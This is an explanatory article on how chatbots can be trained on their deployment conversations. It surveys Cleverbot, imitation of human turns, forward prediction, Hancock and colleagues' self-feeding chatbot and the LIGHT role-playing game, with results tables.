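# How chatbots can learn from their conversations with users without labelled feedback

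## The idea: train the system on what people say to it

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on neural networks that learn from example conversations, usually between people. Developers scrape some of these conversations from the web and pay people to produce others. For *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) started with 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, each paired with the thread that led up to it. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers at random, gave them invented characters and asked them to get to know each other. The resulting collection, PersonaChat, contains 162,064 messages. In both cases, the network is trained only to predict the next message from the conversation so far.

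Once a chatbot is in use, it has many more conversations than its makers could pay for. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to train systems on these deployment conversations without paying anyone to grade the replies. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) called such conversations "abundant, task-specific, dynamic, and cheap". In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues let people play a free role-playing game with chatbots and paid only for the advertisements that attracted players. Each message cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker had.

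Conversations with deployed chatbots also match actual use. Crowdworkers talk about what they are instructed to, and Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3*, Meta's report on its public chatbot, that this is unlikely to track the changing wishes of organic users, meaning people who use a system by choice. People also write differently to chatbots than to humans. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a language model grade users' messages and found that those addressed to human agents scored 14.5 per cent higher on politeness and 5.3 per cent higher on grammar than those addressed to a chatbot. They then trained a model on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested how well it recognised what chatbot users wanted. Adding terse and formal rewrites of the same messages to the training data raised accuracy by 2.9 per cent in relative terms, so the mismatch does reduce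 accuracy, though not by much.

The idea is older than neural chatbots. Jabberwacky, a program by the British developer Rollo Carpenter, went online in 1996 and later became Cleverbot. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), published by Existor, the company that runs Cleverbot, explains that the program stores every line a user types along with what preceded it. To reply, it finds the stored conversation most like the present one and reuses what a person typed at that point. With an empty database, Cleverbot can answer a first "hello" only with "hello". If the user then types "how are you?", it stores that line as something people say after "hello". In a video quoted in Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, Carpenter called the result "a conversational Wikipedia". In 2006, when the database held several million lines, he told MIT Technology Review's *How To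 Be Human* "I need more data". By 2016, Existor estimated that there had been 7 or 8 billion exchanges since the launch, of which the program used 279 million to pick its replies. Cleverbot looks lines up and does not train a model on them, but Existor was already considering training one. It judged the user's side of the logs "nearly 100% reliable" and proposed training on that side alone, with everything else as context.

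### The method

That proposal is, in essence, the basic method. The developer cuts each logged conversation into pairs, each made of a context (all the messages so far) and the message that came next. She throws away every pair whose next message is a bot turn, that is, a message by the system. On the remaining pairs she adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log p(human turn | everything said before it)

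The sum runs over all the human turns in the logs, and p is the probability that the model gives to the message the person wrote. A message given a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds −4.6, so the sum can increase most on human turns to which the model gave a low probability. Developers use the same objective on conversations between people, and only the choice of targets is new. In practice, the model often reads only part of "everything said before". The model of Hancock and colleagues read just the two latest messages.

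In an invented chat of six messages, a bot asks a user how her weekend was (message 1), and she says she went hiking with her sister (2). The bot asks where (3). She names a lake an hour to the north and adds that it rained all day (4). The bot replies that sunshine makes all the difference on a hike (5). She answers that no, it poured, and they ate their sandwiches in the car (6). Each message after the first can be paired with what came before it, which gives five pairs.

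| Context | Next message | Written by | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message 1 | Message 2 | the person | kept |
| Messages 1–2 | Message 3 | the bot | dropped |
| Messages 1–3 | Message 4 | the person | kept |
| Messages 1–4 | Message 5 | the bot | dropped |
| Messages 1–5 | Message 6 | the person | kept |

Messages 2, 4 and 6 become imitation targets, which the model trains to produce. The blunder about sunshine never becomes a target, but it stays in the context of message 6. Nobody has to label anything, because the messages the person typed for her own reasons serve as the right answers. The log already records who wrote each message, so a short script can sort the pairs.

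### Two kinds of chatbot and two measures

How a system calculates p depends on its design. A retrieval model picks its reply from a fixed list of candidates, usually messages from its training data. Hancock and colleagues' model had 127,712 candidates. It turned the context into one list of numbers and each candidate into another, multiplied the two lists together to get a score, and sent the candidate with the highest score. During training, the model scores the true reply alongside replies from other conversations in the same batch. The scores are then converted into probabilities, and p is the probability of the true reply. Developers can read the candidate replies in advance and remove anything offensive, which is why Shuster and colleagues used only retrieval models in their game.

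A generative model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Here p is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the message, each given the context and the tokens before it.

The standard measure for retrieval models is hits@1/20, which is how often the model ranks the true next message above 19 others drawn at random. Random guessing scores 5 per cent. The test is much easier than real use. A model that Hancock and colleagues trained on 131,000 examples from PersonaChat scored 44.7 per cent with 20 candidates, but only 2.5 per cent with 10,000. Some of the misses were surely good replies, since a question about seafood can be answered with either enthusiasm or disgust.

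Researchers usually score generative models by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens, so lower is better. Roller and colleagues found that two models with equal perplexity can behave very differently in conversation, depending on the procedure that turns their probabilities into text. People found short replies dull and long ones rambling, and perplexity doesn't measure either fault. It measures how well a model predicts what a human wrote, which doesn't show that anyone would enjoy talking to it.

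These measures can be used to test whether bot turns need to be left out of the training data. Existor used both sides of the conversation in most of its experiments, because that was easier and doubled the data, but later evidence is against doing so. Hancock and colleagues took a model trained on 20,000 human-human examples, which scored 30.3 per cent on hits@1/20, and added 33,000 bot turns as targets. The score fell to 19.3 per cent. When they added only bot turns that seemed to have satisfied the user, it still fell, to 22.7 per cent. Shuster and colleagues compared human and bot turns from their game as targets, and got 86.05 per cent with human turns and 73.96 per cent with bot turns. Both tests count a human reply as the right answer, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, one would expect bot turns to lower the score, because a model that trains on its own replies learns its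 mistakes as correct answers.

### Situations of the system's own making

Keeping the bot's mistakes in the contexts lets the model learn how people respond in the situations its own errors create. Mistakes like praising the sunshine on a rainy day are common in a mediocre chatbot's logs but rare in transcripts of two people talking.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert, have explained why this matters. A model that copies a good driver has examples only from the middle of the road. Its first mistake puts it on the verge, where it has no examples, so it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the worst case: a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches can make as many as T²ε mistakes,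 on average, over T steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 20 steps, that is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 for a learner that has the same error rate in the situations it reaches by itself.

Their remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), is to let the current model act, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the model reached, add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat. Researchers have since revived the method for language models that work through long tasks. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) shows that such models drift further from the situations an expert would encounter as a task goes on, and describes training runs in which the learner begins a task and the expert finishes it. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a small model and a stronger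 teacher share the turns of a programming task, with the teacher supplying the right action at every turn, including those the small model took. Their larger learner, with 8 billion parameters, solved 29.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, which was 3.6 percentage points more than the best of the other training methods they tried.

Training on deployment conversations follows the same cycle of acting, collecting and retraining. But DAgger's expert tells the learner what it should have done, while the hiker never tells the bot what it should have said instead of message 5. She only writes her own reply, message 6. Every context the method keeps from that chat ends with a bot turn, but in use the bot must answer human turns. The hiker also may not be an expert. DAgger's mathematical guarantee therefore doesn't apply to chat logs, although the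 intuition behind it does.

### What the method takes for granted

To improve the chatbot by training it on her messages, the developer has to assume that people write good replies even after a bad bot turn. Shuster and colleagues explicitly assumed this of sufficiently engaged people. Message 6 fits the assumption because it is a good answer to a foolish remark, but someone else might have typed "what??". Hancock and colleagues normally left out human turns that seemed to express dissatisfaction. When they put those turns back, hits@1/20 fell slightly, by 1.2 percentage points in a model with 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 in one with 131,000.

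The terser, ruder style that people use with chatbots is a drawback here because it passes into the training targets. Still, Zhang and Yu found no significant difference in how informative or clear the messages were. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied a large collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that people adapt to the model's way of writing about as much as they would to another person's. So people seem to keep most of their ordinary conversational habits with chatbots.

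The method also needs a symmetric conversation, in which both sides play the same kind of role and either could have sent the other's messages. Small talk is symmetric, since the hiker could have asked about the weekend and the bot could have answered. A conversation with an assistant is asymmetric, because one side makes requests and the other carries them out. If a person types "write a friendly email to my landlord", a model that imitates her learns to ask for emails. Shuster and colleagues, in the BlenderBot 3 report, ruled out direct imitation in such cases because people who treat a bot as their assistant do not want it to treat them as one. Hancock and colleagues left open whether the human turns might still be useful as a side task.

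The person must also mean no harm, because the sum above rewards the model as much for predicting an insult as for predicting a kind remark. Existor argued that people who swear at Cleverbot or type nonsense are still giving valid human responses. That is true, but developers want good responses, and in practice the company filtered out most swearing and sexual content before Cleverbot could reuse it. Some users set out to corrupt a system, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

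### Other uses of a reply, and explicit labels

Message 6 is also good evidence that message 5 was wrong, and a developer can use it as evidence without training the model to imitate it. Evidence about a bot's message that comes from what the person does next is called implicit feedback. Because the model doesn't have to imitate the user, this approach suits assistants as well as small talk. Hancock and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to tell from a bot's message alone whether the user will be satisfied, but a reply such as "What are you talking about?" leaves little doubt that they weren't.

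Most follow-up messages are harder to interpret than that, and researchers disagree about how useful they are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of users' feedback to improve models and saw gains on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such disappointing results partly to the language models used as judges, which often fail to recognise a corrected answer. In their test on real conversations, a large model revising a faulty answer addressed the user's complaint in 89 per cent of cases when it could read the complaint and in 70 per cent when it could not. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the automatic check agreed only weakly with a human annotator on those conversations.

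An explicit label is a judgement that someone deliberately gives for training, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down on a reply or a ranking of several possible replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that much of the recent progress in making language models follow people's wishes relies on such labels. But they require curated datasets with a judgement on each reply, and asking users for them can disrupt the conversation, as Liu and colleagues note.

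## The self-feeding chatbot: imitating satisfied users and questioning dissatisfied ones

Hancock and colleagues presented the first full version of the method in July 2019, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence. Their "self-feeding chatbot" learns from users in two ways. While a user seems satisfied, the developer saves her messages as examples for the bot to imitate. When she seems dissatisfied, the bot asks what it should have said, and the developer trains it to predict her answer. The second part grew out of an earlier technique called forward prediction.

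### Forward prediction

In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) tested whether a model could learn to answer questions from a teacher's comments alone. He used short stories about people moving between rooms, with questions such as "Where is Mary?", and a scripted teacher that replied to each answer with a line like "Yes, that's right!" or "No, the answer is kitchen". One training method has the model imitate only answers that come with a reward, a number that marks an answer as good. Without rewards, the model has nothing to imitate. Forward prediction instead trains the model to predict the teacher's reply from the question and the learner's answer.

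It may not be obvious why this would make a model better at answering. Suppose the learner said "bedroom" when Mary was in the kitchen. A model can reliably predict "No, the answer is kitchen" only if it can work out where Mary is. Weston designed his network so that this knowledge ends up in the part that answers questions. A lower part reads the story and the question and gives each candidate answer i a probability pᵢ. An upper part then computes

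o = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ + β · [i is the answer given])

The list of numbers vᵢ represents candidate i, and the bracket equals 1 for the answer the learner gave and 0 for every other candidate. β is another list of numbers, learned in training, that marks the learner's answer. If the learner said "bedroom" and the lower part gave that answer a probability of 0.02, o contains only 0.02 of the marker, and the upper part can learn that such a small amount usually precedes a "no". If the learner had said "kitchen", with a probability of 0.9, o would contain 0.9 of the marker. Training adjusts both parts together, and the marker helps to predict the teacher's response only when the lower part's probabilities are good. After training, the developer removes the upper part, leaving a model that answers questions.

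Weston generated the learner's answers for the training data so that half, a tenth or a hundredth of them were correct. Models trained by forward prediction, without rewards, answered 100, 98 and 99 per cent of the test questions correctly. Models trained by imitating rewarded answers got 20, 22 and 29 per cent right. On a much larger set of questions about films, forward prediction scored 60, 53 and 58 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only on correct answers.

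These results depended heavily on the teacher supplying the right answer whenever the learner was wrong. When the teacher said only whether an answer was right, accuracy on the stories was 93 per cent when half the training answers were correct and 30 per cent when 1 per cent were. It also helped that the wrong answers were random. When Weston made about half of the wrong answers "bathroom", accuracy fell from 93 to 68 per cent.

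In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) had the model being trained answer the questions itself, unlike in Weston's experiments, and retrained it after each round of answers. Its accuracy on the stories reached 100 per cent in the third round, fell to 30 in the fourth, recovered to 100 in the fifth and fell to 29 in the sixth. Once the model answered well, the teacher rarely said "no", so the model could predict the teacher's replies by always choosing the same one, and it stopped learning the answers. Training on equal amounts of each kind of reply kept accuracy at about 97 per cent.

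Li and colleagues then replaced the script with crowdworkers, who commented on 10,000 of the model's answers to questions about films. A model trained on 1,000 questions with known answers scored 33.3 per cent, and adding forward prediction on the comments raised that to 43.1 per cent. Without the comments, a model needed about 5,000 known answers to do as well, so the 10,000 comments helped about as much as 4,000 extra labels. But the workers could see the correct answers, which people who ask a chatbot a question rarely can.

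The same team also studied bots that ask for help. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), a bot could ask what the teacher meant by a misspelled question such as "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?", or ask for the answer when it lacked a fact. Asking improved learning, both in simulation and with crowdworkers. The bot asked before it answered, and every question had a right answer. Hancock and colleagues' bot made small talk, where there is no set right answer, and asked only after it had gone wrong.

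### The loop

Hancock and colleagues had the bot wait for the user's reaction before asking for help, rather than ask whenever it was unsure of its next message. The user's reaction is a better guide because a poor model is also likely to be a poor judge of its own mistakes. The researchers compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate their own ability.

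The developer first trains two models on labelled data. The chatbot learns from 20,000 messages between people in the PersonaChat dataset. The satisfaction classifier reads the latest part of the conversation, including the user's reaction, and outputs a number from 0 (dissatisfied) to 1 (satisfied). To get training data for the classifier, Hancock and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the bot and rate each of its replies from 1 to 5. They counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the groups apart. They trained the classifier on 1,000 of these examples.

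The bot then goes into use. After each human turn, the classifier calculates a score.

- If the score is above 0.5, the system stores the human turn as an imitation target, with the preceding messages as its context, and the bot carries on.
- If the score is below 0.5, the bot sends "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the system stores the user's answer. The bot thanks her, clears its history and asks for a new topic.

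From time to time the developer retrains the chatbot on everything collected so far. She can move the threshold to get more of one kind of example and fewer of the other.

When the hiker in the earlier example objects that it poured, the bot could ask what it should have said, and she might answer "you could have asked if we got wet". The system would pair her answer with the conversation up to message 4, in which she mentioned the rain, and leave out the bot's bad reply that followed. Ordinary imitation can't produce this pair, because the pair's context ends with a human turn. Her answer also tells the bot what to do in a situation it handled badly, as the expert does in DAgger. But it is no longer implicit feedback. She gives it on purpose to correct the bot, so it is close to an explicit label, although it is in ordinary language and part of the conversation.

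People answered the question in various ways. Hancock and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reply the bot could have sent | 53.0% | "my favorite food is pizza" |
| A reply inside a suggestion | 24.5% | "you could have said 'yes, I'm happy it's friday.'" |
| An instruction | 14.5% | "answer the question about having children!" |
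| Several options | 8.0% | "you could have said yes or no" and a further idea |

Nearly half of these would be strange things for a chatbot to say, and nobody cleaned them up. Here the researchers borrowed from forward prediction. They put a special token in front of each answer and trained the same network on two tasks, so that in effect it maximises

Σ log p(human turn | context) + w · Σ log p(answer to the question | context before the bad reply)

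Reply selection and feedback prediction share all their parameters, while the satisfaction classifier has its own. The special token separates the two tasks so that the network doesn't use feedback phrases such as "you could have said" in ordinary conversation. To predict that a user will ask for an answer about her children, the model has to identify children as the topic of her question, which can also help it choose an ordinary reply. The researchers tuned the weight w for each mixture of data, to values between 0.5 and 1.5.

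The published conversations include many failures. One worker asked whether the bot was a boy or a girl, and the bot asked for jokes. When the bot asked what it should have said, the worker replied "i was talking about your gender", which gives a model little to learn from. In another conversation, a worker complained "that has nothing to do with what i said", and the bot then described how it straightens its hair. The classifier had missed the complaint, so the system would have stored the complaint as an example to imitate.

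### What each kind of example added

Hancock and colleagues had crowdworkers act as users and told them to talk as they would to someone they had just met. The first 17,250 conversations, of ten turns each, yielded 40,000 answers to the bot's question, or a little over two per conversation. After retraining, the bot collected 20,000 more answers. The researchers compared models trained on different amounts of human-human data, with and without 60,000 imitation examples and 60,000 feedback examples (the answers to the question). The figures are hits@1/20 percentages, averaged over 20 training runs.

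| Added examples | 20,000 human-human | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 imitation | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 60,000 feedback | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Adding both kinds of examples to 20,000 human-human examples raises the score by 9.4 points. This is slightly better than tripling the human-human data, which raises the score to 39.1. With imitation alone, 60,000 examples raise the score to 35.4, less than the 36.2 reached by adding 20,000 human-human examples. So on this test, a message written to the bot was less than a third as useful as a message written to another person.

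Imitation adds almost nothing when human-human data is plentiful. With 131,000 human-human examples, adding imitation examples raised the score from 44.7 to 45.0, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. Doubling the imitation examples from 20,000 to 40,000 didn't help either, as the score went from 45.5 to 45.1. Feedback examples were more useful, with 20,000 of them helping about as much as 60,000 imitation examples.

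Hancock and colleagues attributed the difference to where the examples come from. The system keeps an imitation example only when the user seems content, so most of these examples show the bot situations it can already handle, while every feedback example comes from an apparent mistake. To test this, they trained a model on 20,000 human-human and 40,000 feedback examples. It scored 36.7 when all the feedback came from one version of the bot and 37.1 when half came from a retrained version, a small but statistically significant gain. Fresh imitation examples were no better than old ones (35.3 against 35.4). The gain from fresh feedback fits the reasoning behind DAgger.

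The test may also be unfair to imitation. All the test conversations were between two people, so a model got no credit for coping with the odd situations that a bot's own errors create, and the table doesn't measure how much imitation helped in conversations with the bot. The researchers also reported no ratings from people who talked to the retrained bot. When they made the ranking task harder by using 10,000 candidates, the gain from both kinds of examples shrank to 0.3 points for the model with 131,000 human-human examples (from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent), though the model with 20,000 rose from 0.8 to 2.0 per cent.

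### Which messages to leave out

Hancock and colleagues provided the first evidence that developers should leave bot turns out of the training targets. As described earlier, adding them damaged a model trained on 20,000 human-human examples. It also damaged a model trained on 131,000, whose score fell from 44.7 to 39.0. When they added only the bot turns that seemed to satisfy users, the score fell to 40.4.

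It is easier to find the chatbot's worst messages than its best ones. An attempt to train a better filter for the best replies used more than 34,000 examples and counted only replies rated 5 as excellent. Even when the filter had to find just a tenth of the excellent replies, no more than 70 per cent of the replies it picked were excellent, which was too few to improve the chatbot. The conversation after an excellent reply looks like any normal conversation between people, and recognising a suitable next message is the same skill the chatbot is still learning. Complaints are much more alike, since most of them express confusion or ask what the bot meant.

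The classifier mattered less for filtering the human turns than for deciding when to ask the question. With 20,000 human-human examples, filtering accounted for only 1.2 of the 5.1 points gained from imitation. With 131,000 examples, it prevented a loss twice as large as the gain from imitation.

Hancock and colleagues compared how well several methods detected bad replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that were bad, recall is the share of bad replies that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two into a score with a maximum of 1.

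| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence in the chosen reply | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Six hand-written text patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 rated examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 40,000 rated examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The chatbot's own uncertainty was nearly useless for detecting bad replies. At its best setting, this method flagged almost every bad reply, but most of the replies it flagged were fine. When at least half the flags had to be correct, it found only 4 per cent of the bad replies. Uncertainty can be high simply because several good replies are possible. The hand-written patterns, which looked for phrases such as "what do you mean", were usually right but missed most complaints.

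The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier reads the user's reaction and the uncertainty measures don't. A bot that could predict its mistakes would spare the user from seeing them, whereas the classifier can only help after the user has seen them. Still, the reaction clearly contains a lot of information, at least when crowdworkers write it. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a classifier judged bot replies with about 75 per cent accuracy from the conversation and the reply alone, and with about 95 per cent when it could also read the next human message.

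Those crowdworkers were told to say what was wrong after each bad reply, but organic users have no such instructions. Shi and colleagues applied the same classifier to 923 replies from a public chatbot, without training it on that chatbot's conversations. Giving it the user's next message raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.71, but accuracy averaged over good and bad replies rose only from 56.6 to 59.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A system that relied on this classifier would often apologise for good replies and imitate complaints about bad ones. Part of the drop from the crowdworker results may come from the change of chatbot rather than the change of users.

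### Asking for a better reply in other settings

Hancock and colleagues expected questioning dissatisfied users to remain useful in asymmetric conversations, where imitating satisfied users may not work, because the answers concern the bot's side of the conversation. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, tested this with chatbots of about 3 billion parameters that could search the internet. Crowdworkers asked the chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. After an unsatisfactory reply, the worker wrote what was wrong with it and chose a cause from a list. If the cause was not the search, the worker also wrote a better reply. The conversation then continued as though the bot had sent that reply, which is less disruptive than asking for a new topic.

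The workers judged 33.2 per cent of the original chatbot's replies to be good. Training it to predict the complaints, as Hancock and colleagues did, raised this to 37.0 per cent, and training it on the better replies raised it to 40.3 per cent. For a stronger chatbot, the share rose from 49.3 per cent to 51.3 with the complaints and 52.2 with the better replies. Asking dissatisfied users for feedback therefore still helped with much larger models and with people who wanted something done. Asking for a better reply also seems more effective than asking for an explanation, probably because a model can imitate the reply directly.

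The evidence on predicting complaints is mixed, though. Shi and colleagues tried it on the same collection of conversations, starting from the same chatbot, but used only a fifth of the feedback. The chatbot's score for word overlap with replies that people had suggested fell from 14.7 to 12.6. Xu and colleagues used all the feedback, and the same score rose from 14.7 to 15.6. The most obvious difference is the amount of data, since Shi and colleagues had about 3,800 unsatisfactory replies to learn from and Xu and colleagues had about 18,700. If that is the explanation, learning from complaints in this way requires a large number of them.

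Forward prediction has also reappeared in work on large language models. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained models to predict critiques of their own answers alongside the usual training on rewards. These models did better on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing than models trained on rewards alone, even though they received no critiques during the test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, applied the same principle to agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. An agent booking a flight, for instance, learns to predict the error message that follows an invalid date. Across eight environments, agents that first learned to predict the results of their own actions outperformed those that only imitated experts. Both results suggest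 that forward prediction can help large models as well as tiny networks. But the critiques came from an automated judge and the error messages from software, and both are more regular than the reactions of chatbot users.

### How far the results reach

The biggest reason for caution about the self-feeding chatbot is that it learned from crowdworkers, who were paid to keep talking to a bot that apologised every few turns. Ordinary users might ignore its requests for feedback or leave. Xu and colleagues warned that asking for detailed feedback could put people off and so reduce the amount of data, and suggested that lighter or more natural forms might work better in public. Shuster and colleagues also described the self-feeding chatbot's data as limited because it came from paid workers, and gave this as a reason for moving to a game that people played by choice.

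Hancock and colleagues deliberately left the workers' messages unfiltered, even though some workers gave poor answers, misunderstood the instructions or treated the bot as a search engine. The bot still improved, which is encouraging. But nobody in the experiment was trying to teach it something bad, and the satisfaction classifier doesn't protect against that, because a user who writes offensive messages can still be satisfied with the conversation.

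The chatbot was also tiny by later standards. It had one or two layers, and training took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, according to ParlAI's *Self-feeding Chatbot*, the project page for the released code and data. It was not first trained on the 1.5 billion Reddit examples that Roller and colleagues later used. The benefit of imitation nearly vanished with 131,000 human-human examples, so it might vanish entirely for a model trained on vastly more human conversation. But imitation might still help such a model, which has seen few conversations with a chatbot that makes its particular mistakes. The experiment can't settle the question, because it tested small talk between strangers and was scored on human-human conversations.

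Finally, the system needed labels to get started. Its classifier learned from 1,000 rated examples, and the researchers used another 1,500 to tune and test it. With only these 2,500 ratings, the system collected 120,000 training examples, and nobody had to rate anything once the bot was in use. But the ratings described the mistakes of one early chatbot, which were often obvious, such as answering a question about picnics by mentioning a sore knee. As a chatbot improves, its mistakes and people's reactions to them become subtler, so a developer who kept using this method would probably need new ratings from time to time.

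## The LIGHT role-playing game: learning from unpaid players

The self-feeding chatbot learned from paid crowdworkers. In 2020, Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tried learning from people who took part for fun, by putting chatbots into a free fantasy game. They also simplified the method. They trained each new model on the messages that players had written to the old ones, without having the bots ask what they should have said or using a classifier to judge whether players were satisfied. This makes the game the clearest test of what imitation can do by itself.

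### The game

The game takes place in LIGHT, a text-only medieval fantasy world. Urbanek, Fan and colleagues had paid crowdworkers to invent its 663 locations and 1,755 characters, including a lonely gravedigger who wants "someone to talk to who isn't dead" (*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, 2019). Pairs of workers then played the characters in conversation, and the game's first chatbots learned from the resulting 110,877 messages.

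*Dialogue in the Wild* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, explains that the game ran on Facebook Messenger and that the researchers found players by advertising to people interested in online and role-playing games. Each player got a character with a backstory and a description of the character's location. A bot played another character in the same place. An episode lasted twelve messages, six from each side. The player could then move to a new location, stay and wait for someone else to arrive, start again with a new pair of characters, or stop.

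Before playing, people agreed to let the researchers use and publish their conversations. The researchers told them in the terms not to reveal personal information, which people are also less likely to mention when playing a character such as a goat or a king. The public dataset contains the players' messages and nothing else about them. When the researchers froze the collection for their experiments, 13,188 people had played. The training portion had 41,131 episodes and 230,992 human messages, about twice as many messages as the crowdsourced set.

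A safety classifier screened messages from both the players and the chatbot. The researchers also checked the locations, characters and candidate replies for offensive language in advance. They thought the fictional setting made some remarks less offensive, since a thief in a game can threaten to steal your money, while the same threat from a digital assistant would be alarming.

### Stars for acting

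To encourage people to play their characters well, an automated "dungeon master" gave them one to four stars for each message. It used a retrieval model to rank the message against candidate replies from the training data, based on the conversation, the setting and the description of the player's character. A message in the top 100 earned four stars, one in the top 1,000 earned three, one in the top 2,000 earned two, and anything else earned one. Players collected badges for high-scoring episodes and competed on a leaderboard.

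This acting score measures how closely a message matches the model's predictions, which is only loosely related to good acting. A witty, unexpected reply might earn only one star. Shuster and colleagues acknowledged that the score was noisy, but they thought it would motivate people to keep playing.

The players' messages were quite different from the crowdworkers', so if players did chase stars by writing the kind of thing the model had already learned from crowdworkers, the effect was limited. Their messages averaged 11.9 words, compared with 18.3 for the crowdworkers. The word "ur" was 93 times as common as in the crowdsourced data, "smiles" 12.9 times, "stab" 8.5 times and "quest" 5.4 times, while "peasant" and "fields" were half as common. The players wanted adventure and strong emotions, while the crowdworkers were willing to discuss everyday topics such as last year's harvest.

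### Three rounds of training

The researchers went through the cycle of collecting, retraining and redeploying as follows.

- **Round 1:** They trained models on the crowdsourced conversations and put them in the game, where players wrote 50,982 messages to them.
- **Round 2:** They added those messages to the training data and put the new models in the game, where players wrote another 180,010 messages.
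- **Round 3:** They trained models on everything collected so far.

The chatbots were retrieval models with 90 million or 622 million parameters, already trained on the 1.5 billion Reddit examples described earlier. The table gives hits@1/20 percentages on conversations from the game and on two crowdsourced test sets, one with locations that appear in the training data and one with new locations.

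| Round | Player messages in training | Game | Crowdsourced, familiar locations | Crowdsourced, new locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 81.61 | 87.12 | 82.43 |
| 2 | 50,982 | 84.60 | 87.65 | 82.70 |
| 3 | 230,992 | 87.63 | 87.72 | 83.48 |

Accuracy rose by 6 points on the game's own conversations, but by only 0.6 and 1.1 points on the crowdsourced ones. The gain in familiar locations may have been small partly because there was little left to learn. Urbanek and colleagues gave people the same ranking task on a sample of the crowdsourced conversations, and these people chose the true reply 87.5 per cent of the time in familiar locations and 91.8 per cent in new ones.

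Generative models followed the same pattern. The researchers trained one with 2.7 billion parameters on the data from each round, without letting players talk to it. Its perplexity on game conversations fell from 13.42 to 12.31 and then to 11.79. Its perplexity on crowdsourced conversations in familiar locations barely changed, falling from 12.67 to 12.54.

These results help answer a question that the self-feeding chatbot work left open, which is whether imitation still helps a model that already has plenty of human-human data. The LIGHT models had been trained on far more human conversation than that chatbot before any player talked to them, and they still improved a good deal on a test made up of conversations with bots. So deployment conversations can help even a model with a lot of other training, provided that the aim is to do well in the same kind of conversation.

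What the models learned is less clear. They may have learned to cope with the odd situations that bots create, as the comparison with DAgger would suggest. They may also have learned players' habits, such as writing "ur" and stabbing other characters. Both would help a developer, but only the first depends on keeping the bot's mistakes in the contexts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

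Shuster and colleagues also expected better models to draw more and better messages from players, which would improve the models further. The scores in the table can't confirm that the messages got better, because each round added more data as well as newer data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides some later evidence that newer data helps. It describes a similar cycle for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained two copies of a model, one on contexts from conversations with the latest version and the other on contexts from earlier versions. In a live test, active users engaged 10.6 per cent more with the first copy than with the second. The training targets differed from those in LIGHT, though, because the model wrote its own replies during training and a second model scored them.

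### What the data cost

The advertisements cost about a fifth as much per message as crowdsourcing. The saving was larger for a given level of accuracy, because the model also learned more from each player message. With equal numbers of training examples, a model trained on player messages scored 83.59 per cent on game conversations, compared with 80.63 per cent for one trained on crowdsourced messages. Reaching 80.63 per cent cost more than eight times as much with crowdsourced messages as with player messages. Training on all the player data gave 85.95 per cent, while crowdsourced data bought for the same price would have given about 77.5 per cent.

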